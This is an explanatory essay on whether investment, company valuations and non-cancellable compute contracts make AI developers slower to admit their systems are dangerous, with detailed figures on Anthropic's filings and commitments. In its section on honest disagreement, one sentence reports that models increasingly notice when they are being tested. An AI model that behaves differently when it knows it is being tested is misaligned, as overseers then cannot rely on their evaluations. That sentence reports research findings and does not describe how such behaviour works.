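# How AI Investment and Company Valuations Affect the Willingness to Admit Danger

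## What does it mean to say that money makes AI danger costly to admit?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) spend heavily on each system long before it earns anything, and investors value these companies on the expectation that the next system will outsell the last. Some researchers argue that this makes the companies, and the governments that court them, slower to accept that a system is dangerous, to say so in public, or to stop selling it. Critics made the same charge against tobacco and oil companies. The AI case is odd, though, because the people who run the leading companies call their technology potentially catastrophic while they race to make it more powerful, as Umoh (2026) observed in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*.

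### What the companies have at stake

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Developers build a model through training, in which computers adjust billions of numbers inside it until it performs well on enormous quantities of data. Inference is running the finished model each time a customer makes a request. Customers pay for inference, so a developer must finance training from earlier sales or outside funding. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science to which over 100 experts contributed, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put the cost of developing a leading model in the hundreds of millions of dollars. They expect the largest training runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if costs keep growing about 3.5-fold a year.

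Training and inference both need data centres, chips and power supply. Spending on such long-lived assets is called capital expenditure. The buyer pays at the start and earns the money back over years of use, but only if demand lasts.

A valuation is the price investors put on a whole company, and for an AI developer it rests mostly on expected growth. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, filed for its first public sale of shares in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October. It reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, and the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) gave estimates of its value as high as $2 trillion. Investors who pay that price are mostly paying for sales of models that do not exist yet. News that makes those models less likely to reach the market can therefore cut the valuation even if this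 year's sales stay the same.

A sunk cost is money that a company cannot recover whatever it decides next, including future bills it can no longer cancel. Anthropic agreed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The Wall Street Journal found that Anthropic cannot cancel most of its cloud-computing contracts, as quoted by the commentator thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A stranded asset is one that loses much of its value early because law, technology or demand has changed. The usual example is an oil field that climate policy leaves undeveloped. A data centre built to train models that a government then forbids would be another.

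Finally, financial exposure is the value that a person, company or state would lose if others accepted a claim of danger and acted on it. Shareholders, lenders, chip makers, employees with stock options and governments that count on growth from AI all have it. People who have never thought about AI risk are also exposed. AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) described optimism about AI as the main driver of stock market gains over the past year.

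### The claim, link by link

The argument is that financial exposure to AI gives people more to lose by admitting danger, and that this makes them less likely to believe in the danger, speak of it or act on it.

Financial exposure to AI fairly clearly makes danger costly to admit, and Anthropic has more or less said so in a filing for investors. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the company's warning that a serious safety incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses that could adversely affect our business". NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company also disclosed that its revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. If it withdrew a model for safety reasons, it would lose the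 income from that model but still have to pay those fixed costs.

The disputed claim is that this cost leads to silence or inaction. Managers may admit a danger anyway because they expect concealment to cost more in the end, through lawsuits or lost trust, or because they care enough about the danger to accept the loss. The law may also penalize silence, as it does in a share prospectus, where American companies must disclose the risks to investors. Anthropic gave 93 of 335 pages to risk factors, compared with 38 of more than 250 for the rocket and AI company SpaceX. Some of this may be candour, but Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks. The page count is therefore weak evidence of how freely Anthropic would speak where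 no law required it to.

"Admitting danger" also has three parts: believing that a system is dangerous, saying so, and acting on it at a cost. One can easily happen without the others. An engineer may believe a system is dangerous and keep quiet. A chief executive may say so on a podcast and release the model the following week. A company may act without believing, because an insurer or a regulator insists. Money affects each part differently, since believing costs no cash, a public statement can move a share price, and withdrawing a system gives up revenue.

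The subject of the admission matters as much as the step. It may be a deployed system, a planned system that is still in training or awaiting release, or future AI in general. If a developer concedes that a deployed system is unsafe, it may have to withdraw the product and face its customers in court. If it concedes the same of a planned system, it faces delay and idle chips. A warning about future AI costs the developer very little at the time, and may even help it, because technology powerful enough to be dangerous also sounds lucrative.

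A company can warn about future AI without admitting that its current product is dangerous. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that "sufficiently advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society". That sentence doesn't refer to any particular product. Suppose, as an invented example, that an outside tester then reports that the Claude model on sale gives dangerous help to weapon makers, and asks the company to withdraw it. Anthropic could dispute the tester's methods and keep selling the model without contradicting its warning to investors. Warnings about future AI therefore don't prove that a developer would be frank about its current product.

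Developers do sometimes admit dangers in systems they have already deployed. In February 2026, Anthropic warned that users could nudge its latest chatbot models towards "knowingly supporting, in small ways, efforts toward chemical weapon development", as The Straits Times reported in *AI ‘arms race’ risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*. Withdrawing the models would have been far more expensive than issuing this warning.

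### Who has made the claim

Three sources come up again and again, and they do not make the same claim.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys the reasons people give for dismissing AI risk and what its author, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, sees as the causes. One is conflict of interest. Yampolskiy argues that people whose careers, funding and stock options depend on unobstructed AI development find it very hard to believe that their product may be unsafe. He says they fear that a first concession will lead to extra safety work, lost competitiveness, a moratorium or a ban. He cites the tobacco and oil companies, and the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. He also reports that after a paper on deliberately malevolent AI, senior researchers contacted its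 writers because they worried that it might affect the field's funding.

All this is plausible, but it rests on analogy and an anecdote. Yampolskiy does not compare researchers who hold stock options with those who do not. He also assumes that the AI safety community is right about the risk, so he tries to explain doubt more than to answer it. His paper's distinctions are more useful. He describes an "implicit" denial in which people accept the science but never act on it, so they complete the first step but fail at the third.

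Bengio and colleagues use the idea of market failure to explain why AI companies may do too little about risks and disclose too little about them. Many harms from AI fall on third parties. When someone uses a model to make fake intimate images, for example, the harm falls on the victim and not the developer, so the developer has too little reason to invest in preventing it. A company that delays a release for more testing also risks losing customers to a less careful rival. Developers know things about their training data and internal test results that outsiders do not, and they often withhold this information for commercial reasons. Bengio and colleagues do not argue that investment makes companies deny danger, and citing the report for that claim stretches it. A company could see a risk clearly and still underinvest in reducing it for the reasons they give.

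Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook, gave the most quoted version. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 17 February 2026, he said, "Each of the CEOs of the main AI companies, I believe, wants to disarm", but they could not do it "unilaterally" because investors would fire them. He said some had said so publicly and some had told him privately. He had said much the same on a podcast on 4 December 2025, according to the episode summary of The Diary Of CEO's *We've Been Lied To About AI!* (2025).

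Russell's testimony is secondhand, and reports of it differ on why executives do not stop. The Straits Times gives investors as the reason. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) gives two reasons: competitors would quickly take the company's place, and investors would oust the chief executive. Both articles paraphrase Russell on investors rather than quoting him. The only executive he names in The Straits Times is Sam Altman of OpenAI, whom he cites for saying that AI could lead to human extinction, not for saying that investors would sack him for stopping.

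Russell describes almost the opposite condition from Yampolskiy. The chief executives he describes already believe AI is dangerous, and some of them say so; money stops them only from acting on that belief. Both men could be right about different people. But further evidence of danger might persuade a researcher who doesn't believe in it, while it wouldn't change the behavior of an executive who already believes in it and expects to lose his job if he acts.

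### Other reasons for reluctance

Money could make a developer slow to admit danger, but at least three other explanations fit much of the same behaviour.

One is honest disagreement. Bengio and colleagues report that tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in real use, and that models have become more likely to notice when someone is testing them, so two careful people can reach different conclusions from the same results. Yampolskiy partly agrees. He calls doubt about future superintelligent systems scepticism rather than denial, because the evidence is weaker. His list of causes also includes several unrelated to money, such as not having read the literature or having met only poor versions of the argument. But weak evidence also gives people room to believe whatever suits them, so the fact that they disagree doesn't show that the disagreement is honest.

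Another explanation is fear of competitors. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will not slow down alone, wants limits on pace to cover the whole industry, and tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own AI research. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, also thought that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. This explanation overlaps with financial exposure, since losing market share hurts a company most when it has a valuation to defend. The two are still distinct, because a developer with no debts or outside shareholders might keep racing if it thinks a more reckless rival would otherwise reach the same capabilities first, and a developer with no rivals might hide a defect to protect its loans.

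The last is national security. Governments increasingly treat AI as a strategic asset, and an official may accept every claim about the danger and still want the system built because they think a hostile state's version would be worse. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that slowing companies and countries could be harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear arms treaties. Russell disagrees. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* (September 2026), he pointed out that states agreed to ban the refrigerant gases that were destroying the ozone layer because the damage threatened all of them.

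### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations all lead to the same refusal, so watching one reluctant company will not tell them apart. The most direct way to do so is to compare parties that have the same evidence but different financial exposure, or to compare one party's conduct before and after it takes on commitments. It also helps to see how companies respond to a proposal that would limit them all at once, since such a limit removes the competitive disadvantage but leaves the financial loss in place.

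| If reluctance comes from | Same evidence, different exposure | Before and after commitments | A limit on all competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial exposure | The more exposed party concedes less | The party concedes less afterwards | It still resists, because its assets lose value |
| Honest disagreement | Views differ, but not in step with exposure | Views change only with the evidence | It resists if it finds the evidence weak |
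| Fear of competitors | The party with the closest rivals concedes least | Little changes unless the race tightens | It accepts, if it trusts the enforcement |
| National security | Views follow loyalty to a state | Little changes unless a rival state gains | It accepts only if rival states join |

Real cases fit the table less neatly. On 15 September 2026, at a conference in San Francisco, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated his call for slower AI development, and the head of the chip maker Nvidia answered "Run as fast as you can", according to the Guardian report in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Nvidia sells to most of the competing developers and profits whoever wins, so its opposition to a general slowdown is what we would expect from its financial exposure. But Anthropic also has an enormous amount to lose,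 and its chief executive asked for the slowdown. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, backed him. Their position fits fear of competitors better than financial exposure, although asking for a common limit risks little while nobody expects to get one. Amodei and the head of Nvidia also had different evidence, since Anthropic has inside knowledge of its own models that Nvidia lacks.

Selection could also make a developer's staff look less worried than outsiders, even if owning shares had never changed anyone's mind. People who find the danger convincing may leave, as the researcher Jacob Coxon did when he quit Anthropic, or never join. But Russell says that more than 1,000 researchers at frontier companies have signed a letter warning of enormous risk to humanity, so financial exposure does not silence everyone.

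Russell has also responded to cynics who say developers talk about extinction to inflate their share price. He said Altman was giving the same warning in 2015, before OpenAI existed, when he had no financial reason to. This is a good argument against the cynics, but it is weaker evidence on whether money suppresses admissions. Altman kept warning about future AI as OpenAI grew, but he had no product on sale in 2015, so there is no earlier record of what he would have conceded about one.

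## Who would lose money if an AI system were judged unsafe, and how much?

The loss depends on how much the verdict covers. If a regulator made one developer withdraw one model, that developer would lose the model's sales and its rivals would probably pick up the customers. Cloud companies and chip makers that also supply the rivals might lose almost nothing. A finding that nobody can safely build more powerful models would cost all of these companies money, as well as the lenders that financed the data centres and anyone whose pension holds technology shares.

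These parties would also lose in different ways. A developer would lose revenue but still have to pay its fixed costs. A lender would lose money only if a borrower stopped paying. A shareholder could lose money within the hour, because the share price falls as soon as other investors lower their expectations. Anthropic is the best-documented case, since it had to publish its accounts and describe its main contracts before selling shares to the public in November 2026.

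### What Anthropic earns and what it owes

Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the three months to the end of September, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It still made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. The company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing capacity rented at short notice and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme.

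The net loss looks far worse. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) put it at $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but about $94.3 billion of that was an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares, and the value of what it owed on them rose with its valuation. Most of the loss therefore came from investors' optimism, so the total is a poor guide to how soon Anthropic could run out of money.

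The cost of a safety finding to Anthropic would depend on whether it had to stop selling models or stop training new ones. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates that $2.38 billion of this went on serving customers and at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use. If Anthropic had to withdraw Claude, it would lose nearly all its revenue. If it only had to stop training, it would keep that revenue and could rent some of the idle chips to customers, because demand has exceeded its capacity. The loss would then be mostly in its share price, which depends on future models.

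The bills are harder to reduce because several of Anthropic's largest contracts are take-or-pay commitments, under which the buyer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists Anthropic's minimum payments: Microsoft is due $44.9 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Google $121.3 billion. Spread evenly over the length of the contracts, they come to about $34 billion a year. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Anthropic told investors in a September draft quoted in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Its contract with Amazon has similar terms. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, described all three sets of payments as due "regardless of actual usage".

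Anthropic can leave its cloud contracts in some cases. The cloud companies must first deliver the capacity, and Anthropic can cancel any block that Microsoft has not delivered. It can also leave if a supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach. But apart from the SpaceXAI contract, none of the exits that Tom's Hardware lists would let Anthropic leave because it had decided that a model was too dangerous to run.

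SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, rents Nvidia chips to Anthropic and also competes with it. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors), citing SpaceX's prospectus, reports that the original May 2026 agreement required Anthropic to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and allowed either side to cancel. Aesop Academy (2026) gave the notice period as 90 days. The companies have since enlarged the deal to as much as $120.5 billion. Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the chips are running, which it expects in December 2026.

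Either company can still leave on 90 days' notice, but only after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. Once Anthropic can give notice on everything, three more months at the full rate would cost it about $9 billion, less than a tenth of the headline sum. Its competitor can also give notice, so Anthropic could lose the chips at a time that suits the competitor.

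### How long could Anthropic keep paying?

At the end of September, Anthropic held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, and it could draw on $14.8 billion of credit. Anthropic (2026) announced that its public offering then raised about $91.6 billion before fees. It also sold $26.0 billion of shares privately to business partners. Mint's *Anthropic made record $81.3bn in IPO, but where the money is going*, citing a Financial Times analysis, put the company's resulting available funds at around $250 billion.

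Against this, Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion in total before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). In the extreme case where Anthropic lost every customer, cancelled nothing and borrowed nothing, the $250 billion would cover the first year. The bills after that average roughly $117 billion a year, so the money would run out about two and a half years after sales stopped, or sooner if it also had to cover staff pay.

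If the withdrawal lasted only six months, Anthropic could pay its computing bills from cash, since they come to about $35 billion for half of the first year. It would lose sales and perhaps customers for good, but it couldn't honestly cite bankruptcy as a reason to refuse a short pause.

Over a longer period, Anthropic's ability to pay for its contracts depends on growth. Tom's Hardware estimated that its five largest contracts with stated sums would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers had delivered everything. Even at the third quarter's pace, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year. Amodei told the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten. That is a sensible precaution against weak demand, but it might not cover an order to stop selling, which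 would cut revenue much further than a slow year.

### Why reports of the commitments differ so much

Press totals for Anthropic's spending commitments range from about $450 billion to over $900 billion. They differ partly because Anthropic signed new deals throughout the autumn and partly because reporters counted different things. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which relayed Fortune's reporting, and Tom's Hardware give ranges of $542–567 billion and $782–807 billion.

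| Total | Documents behind it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About $450 billion | October draft of the prospectus | Cloud agreements over the next seven to ten years, apparently without the chips that Anthropic leases through Broadcom |
| At least $518 billion | September draft | Deals with six partners, including the largest possible bill from SpaceXAI |
| $542–567 billion | October prospectus | $417 billion of agreements with computing suppliers, plus $125–150 billion of Google chips due in 2028–2031 |
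| $782–807 billion | October prospectus | Every deal for which Anthropic gave a sum, with minimums, maximums and estimates added together |
| $895.4 billion | Amendment of 2 November | All purchase commitments and leases, without the Google chips due in 2028–2031 or a deal with the chip maker AMD |
| $900.9 billion | Amendment of 10 November | The same items, brought up to date |

The amounts that CNA reported add up to the $518 billion: $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for the Broadcom leases, up to $84.5 billion for SpaceXAI and $20 billion for AMD. The Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom deals make up 80 per cent of the total, which matches the share that Anthropic called non-cancelable or payable regardless of usage.

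That 80 per cent shouldn't be applied to the later totals. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing, sites and regulatory approval. Anthropic has committed more firmly to the remaining 76 per cent, about $682 billion.

The named contracts also fall about $250 billion short of the official total. Those with Broadcom, Google, Amazon, SpaceXAI, Microsoft and two smaller suppliers, Nscale and Lambda, add up to about $644 billion. The missing money must be in deals that Anthropic did not itemise. Some of it probably pays for "Anthropic Direct", a programme in which partners provide land, power and buildings while Anthropic leases the computing capacity itself.

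The Wall Street Journal's $450 billion figure covers cloud agreements, so it is a different measure from the $451.6 billion of all commitments that falls due before 2031, though the amounts are close. UA.News dated the $417 billion to 31 December 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, which put Anthropic's purchase commitments at $55 billion at the end of that year.

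None of these totals is an exact measure of what Anthropic would lose. The $900.9 billion leaves out the future Google chips and the AMD deal, which would take the total past $1 trillion, but it includes payments for capacity that suppliers may never deliver. The $70.7 billion due within the year matters much more than a lease payment in 2045 to a company deciding whether to withdraw a model next month.

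### OpenAI still needs investors to say yes

OpenAI has made promises on a similar scale. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025) listed a five-year, $300 billion partnership with Oracle, which averages $60 billion a year. OpenAI had also agreed to obtain six gigawatts of computing power from AMD and ten from Nvidia. It expects to share the costs of Stargate, its $500 billion AI infrastructure project, with Oracle, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX.

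Headline sums like these are a poor guide to what OpenAI would owe if it changed its plans. SpaceXAI's contract with Anthropic is nominally worth up to $120.5 billion, but Anthropic will soon be able to leave it for less than a tenth of that. OpenAI is private and has published no comparable contracts, so outsiders can't check its commitments in the same way.

As of June 2026, investors had last valued OpenAI at $852 billion. Fortune (2026) relayed reports that OpenAI's finances were weaker than Anthropic's and that fewer buyers wanted its existing shares. OpenAI has filed confidentially to go public, but Altman said it would not do so this year. According to Mint, OpenAI's losses and need for money already made going public difficult, and Anthropic's falling share price could make investors more demanding.

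The cost of admitting danger depends on whether a company has already raised its money. If Anthropic's shares fall, it keeps the cash it raised in November. If investors lower their valuation of OpenAI before it sells shares, it must sell more of the company to raise the same amount, or raise less. Bad news about safety would therefore threaten OpenAI's budget, but at least for now it would mostly threaten the wealth of Anthropic's shareholders rather than Anthropic's own budget.

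SoftBank would lose money in two ways. It is a large OpenAI shareholder, so a lower valuation would make its stake worth less. It has also agreed to help pay for buildings that are only worth the money if OpenAI keeps growing.

### The companies that rent out the chips

Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. One hyperscaler can have several ties to a single developer, as Amazon does to Anthropic. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum payments make up about 19 per cent of the roughly $578 billion of signed orders that Amazon's cloud business has yet to fulfil. According to Mint's *Explained*, Amazon has also invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, may invest another $20 billion, and has agreed to provide up to $15 billion of financing as Anthropic reaches set levels of computing capacity. Amazon also built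 a data-centre campus called Rainier for Anthropic's models.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also help sell Claude. In the first half of 2026, 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came through their clouds. If Anthropic withdrew Claude, they would immediately lose their cut of those sales. The take-or-pay terms would still oblige Anthropic to make its minimum payments to them, so Anthropic would bear that part of the loss unless it ran out of money and stopped paying.

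For this reason a venture investor, Veni Dhir, called the infrastructure companies the "biggest guaranteed winners" in Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026). "Guaranteed" is a little too strong, because the cloud companies have to build or rent the capacity first, and a developer that owes more than it can earn may not be able to honour the guarantee. But the cloud companies also have income from shops, search engines and office software. Microsoft also supplies both OpenAI and Anthropic, so if one were judged unsafe, its customers might simply move to the other.

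A finding against the whole industry would leave the hyperscalers with buildings and chips bought for customers who were no longer coming. They would have to take write-downs, which means lowering the recorded value of those assets in their accounts. Microsoft's capital expenditure was just under $50 billion in its latest quarter, and would have been higher if rented chips had not arrived late, according to Sean's coverage. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that even Google, one of the world's most profitable companies, planned to raise $80 billion in outside money for its AI build-out.

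Amazon has also signed about $165 billion of leases that have not yet begun. Under American accounting rules, a company adds a lease to its balance sheet only when it can start using the property or equipment. Until then, the lease appears in the notes to the accounts, and Amazon's recorded debts don't include it.

Neoclouds, smaller and often heavily indebted companies that rent out AI chips, have far fewer resources to absorb a loss. Anthropic has agreed to pay Nscale up to $44.6 billion into 2033 and Lambda about $41.3 billion into 2034. Nscale can bill only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted, and either party can end $34.9 billion of the Lambda deal if Lambda doesn't secure its building in time. A neocloud that borrows to buy chips needs the rent to repay the loan. If a safety finding reduced demand across the industry, the chips' resale value would fall along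 with the rent, so the neocloud couldn't rely on selling them to make up for the lost income.

### Chip makers and their lenders

A chip maker normally gets its money when it delivers, so it would lose only future orders if AI companies stopped buying. But chip makers have begun to finance their customers, so they could also lose money on chips they have already sold.

Broadcom, which helps Google design its AI chips, is the clearest example. In a $63 billion deal announced on 26 October, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom must cover any gap between 72.5 per cent of the outstanding debt and the price the equipment sells for, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. The most Broadcom could have to pay is about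 $43 billion. If, for example, Anthropic stopped paying with $40 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion to bring the total to the guaranteed $29 billion, and the lenders would still be $11 billion short.

The size of the losses would depend heavily on the price of the chips. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA noted that Google's specialised chips are riskier to lease to a new customer than Nvidia's, because fewer companies can use them. A safety finding against the whole industry would make a new customer even harder to find.

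In deals of this kind, a separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and rents them to the developer, which keeps the loan itself off the developer's balance sheet. In June, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were reportedly arranging another such deal, worth about $36 billion and also supported by Broadcom. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* could not confirm that it had closed. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, told Fortune that suppliers' guarantees may make individual lenders safer while concentrating the risk in the wider financial system.

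Anthropic would face worse terms under one financing agreement if it lost enough sales. It may issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom to help pay its leases. The interest rate is normally 9 per cent. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 per cent and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at 85 per cent of the market price, which would leave existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. The reported terms make no exception for sales given up for safety. It is unclear how much revenue Anthropic would have to lose before the worse terms applied, so withdrawing a minor product might not matter.

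Ordinary lenders earn the same interest whether Anthropic does well or brilliantly, so they care mainly about whether it survives. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to thezvi. Amodei has said he hopes Anthropic will reach investment grade and borrow more.

Some of Anthropic's suppliers have also bought its shares. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC together bought the $26.0 billion of stock that Anthropic sold privately. If Anthropic ran into trouble, they could lose a customer and part of their investment at the same time.

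### Shareholders, staff and savers

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including employees' stock options and restricted shares, according to Gulf News' *AI giant Anthropic achieves historic $1.75 trillion valuation on first trading day*. When trading began on 19 November, the shares opened at $111.50, briefly valuing Anthropic at about $2 trillion, and closed at $97.17, or about $1.75 trillion. Observer's earlier figure of $1.02 trillion was lower than $1.5 trillion mostly because it counted only the shares that would be outstanding after the sale, though it also used a lower price of $78.

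IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* reported that by 25 November the share price had fallen to $82.79, just below the offering price. Anthropic's market value had dropped by roughly $260 billion from the first day's close in four trading days. The drop was about as large as the company's cash holdings, but it did not affect the company's ability to pay its bills.

How much a fall in share price hurts shareholders depends on when they bought. Anthropic was valued at $183 billion when it raised money in September 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and at $965 billion in May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). An investor from 2025 could see the shares halve and still have a large profit, while someone who bought on the first afternoon was losing money within a week.

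Anthropic's seven founders have the most to lose on paper. They own about 10 per cent of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the listing price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*. They sold shares worth about $1.96 billion in the offering and have pledged 80 per cent of their personal equity to philanthropy. If they keep the pledge, charities would bear most of any loss.

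Anthropic's founders also control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust elects a majority of the board. Russell's claim that investors would fire a chief executive who stopped therefore doesn't fit Anthropic well. Public shareholders could sell, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money later, but they could not outvote the founders. The Financial Times analysis that Mint relayed suggested that a weak share price might not change management's priorities much after such a large fundraising.

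Employees have less money at stake than the founders but are often less protected, because their salary and much of their wealth can depend on the same company. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September and 1.77 billion stock options outstanding. An option lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price, so it is worth exercising only while the market price is higher. A large enough fall can make the option worthless even if the share still has value.

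Some insiders have already reduced their exposure. On the first day of trading, staff and early investors other than the founders could sell about 315 million shares, worth about $26 billion at the listing price. Researchers could compare how freely employees speak about danger before and after they sell, though people who already doubt the company may sell first, which could bias the comparison.

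Pension savers could lose money even if they have never heard of Anthropic. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan and funds affiliated with BlackRock invested in the company's September 2025 funding round. The analytics firm Intropic estimates in The Korea Times that index funds, which buy the shares on a set list, may take up to 30 per cent of the shares in the public offering by the end of the year. Many savers already had a larger stake in AI through Nvidia and Microsoft, which were worth $3.6 trillion and $3.8 trillion on the day Anthropic listed. Each saver's share of a loss would usually be small, and savers have no say in what a developer admits.

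### How much of the money could anyone get back?

Adding these sums together would count some money more than once, because the same dollar can be a bill for one company, a future sale for another and part of a third's share price. For example, a leasing company repays its lenders from Anthropic's rent, and much of Anthropic's valuation depends on what investors think it will earn with the computing power it has promised to buy.

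Investors can still sell their shares, whereas the money spent on last year's electricity is gone, though a convincing claim of danger would lower the share price. The table therefore counts shares as expected value, regardless of what their owners paid. The sums in the middle rows, both firm and conditional, come from Infobae's figures for the 2 November amendment.

| How far someone could recover it | Anthropic | Other parties | What a serious safety finding would do |
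|---|---|---|---|
| Already spent | About $26 billion on computing from January 2025 to September 2026 | Finished data centres, such as Amazon's Rainier campus | Anthropic gets nothing back. Owners can reuse buildings and chips if other customers want them. |
| Owed and not cancellable | About $682 billion, including most of what it owes Broadcom, Google and Amazon | Broadcom's guarantee of up to about $43 billion on leased equipment | Anthropic keeps paying as suppliers deliver. If it defaults, suppliers and lenders take the loss. |
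| Planned, but cancellable or conditional | About $213.8 billion, probably including most of the SpaceXAI deal. A further $125–150 billion of Google chips and over $20 billion of AMD equipment have no fixed price. | The unbuilt part of the $500 billion Stargate plan; Amazon's option to invest another $20 billion in Anthropic | Much of this money might never leave its owners' accounts. |
| Expected value only | About $1.5 trillion at the listing price | OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion as of June 2026; unsold shares and options held by staff | Investors could erase a large part of it in days, before anyone had missed a payment. |

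## Why would money already spent or promised raise the cost of an admission?

In principle, it shouldn't. If a developer spends $5 billion training a model and then finds that the model is dangerous, it has spent the money whether it releases the model or shelves it. Take-or-pay bills are also due whether or not the company admits the danger. A rational company would ignore both sums, because nothing it decides now can change them.

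Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, illustrate the principle with two friends who have tickets to a football game. One won his ticket in a radio contest, and the other paid $12 for his. A blizzard begins as they get ready to leave. The contest winner wants to stay home, but his friend insists on going because he doesn't want to waste the $12. If three hours in the snow would be more miserable than the game is enjoyable, both of them should stay home.

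Past spending can still change how much a company has left to lose. Suppose the $5 billion model would earn $8 billion after running costs. If the developer abandons the model before training, it gives up the $8 billion but saves the $5 billion, for a net loss of $3 billion. If it abandons the model after training, the $5 billion is already spent, so it loses the full $8 billion. Abandoning the model has become more expensive, even though the developer correctly ignores the sunk cost.

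Promised money raises the cost of an admission in the same way. A developer might sell $10 billion of services a year from one model and pay $6 billion for the chips that run it. If it can cancel the chips, withdrawing the model for a year would cost it $4 billion. If a take-or-pay contract means it must still pay for the chips, and it can't find another use for them, withdrawing it would cost $10 billion.

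Arkes and Blumer tell a story about Thomas Edison that shows this reasoning can be sensible. In the 1880s, Edison's lamp factory was running below capacity. He calculated that he could make 25 per cent more lamps for only 2 per cent more money, since he was paying for most of the factory anyway, and he sold the extra lamps in Europe at a profit. A developer with chips it has to pay for is in much the same position, because almost everything it earns by keeping a model on sale helps to pay bills it would owe anyway.

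### How likely does the harm have to be?

Let C be what it costs a company to admit that a system is dangerous, L the loss that the company itself would bear if the harm happened, and p the probability of that harm if the company says nothing. Assume for simplicity that an admission prevents the harm. Keeping quiet then costs the company p × L on average, so it does better by admitting the danger when p × L is greater than C, or in other words when

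p > C / L.

For example, suppose an admission would cost $20 billion and the harm would cost society $2 trillion. The company is worth only $200 billion, and its owners can't lose more than that, because limited liability protects their other property. On purely financial grounds, the company should admit the danger only if the harm is more than 10 per cent likely, while the threshold for society is 1 per cent.

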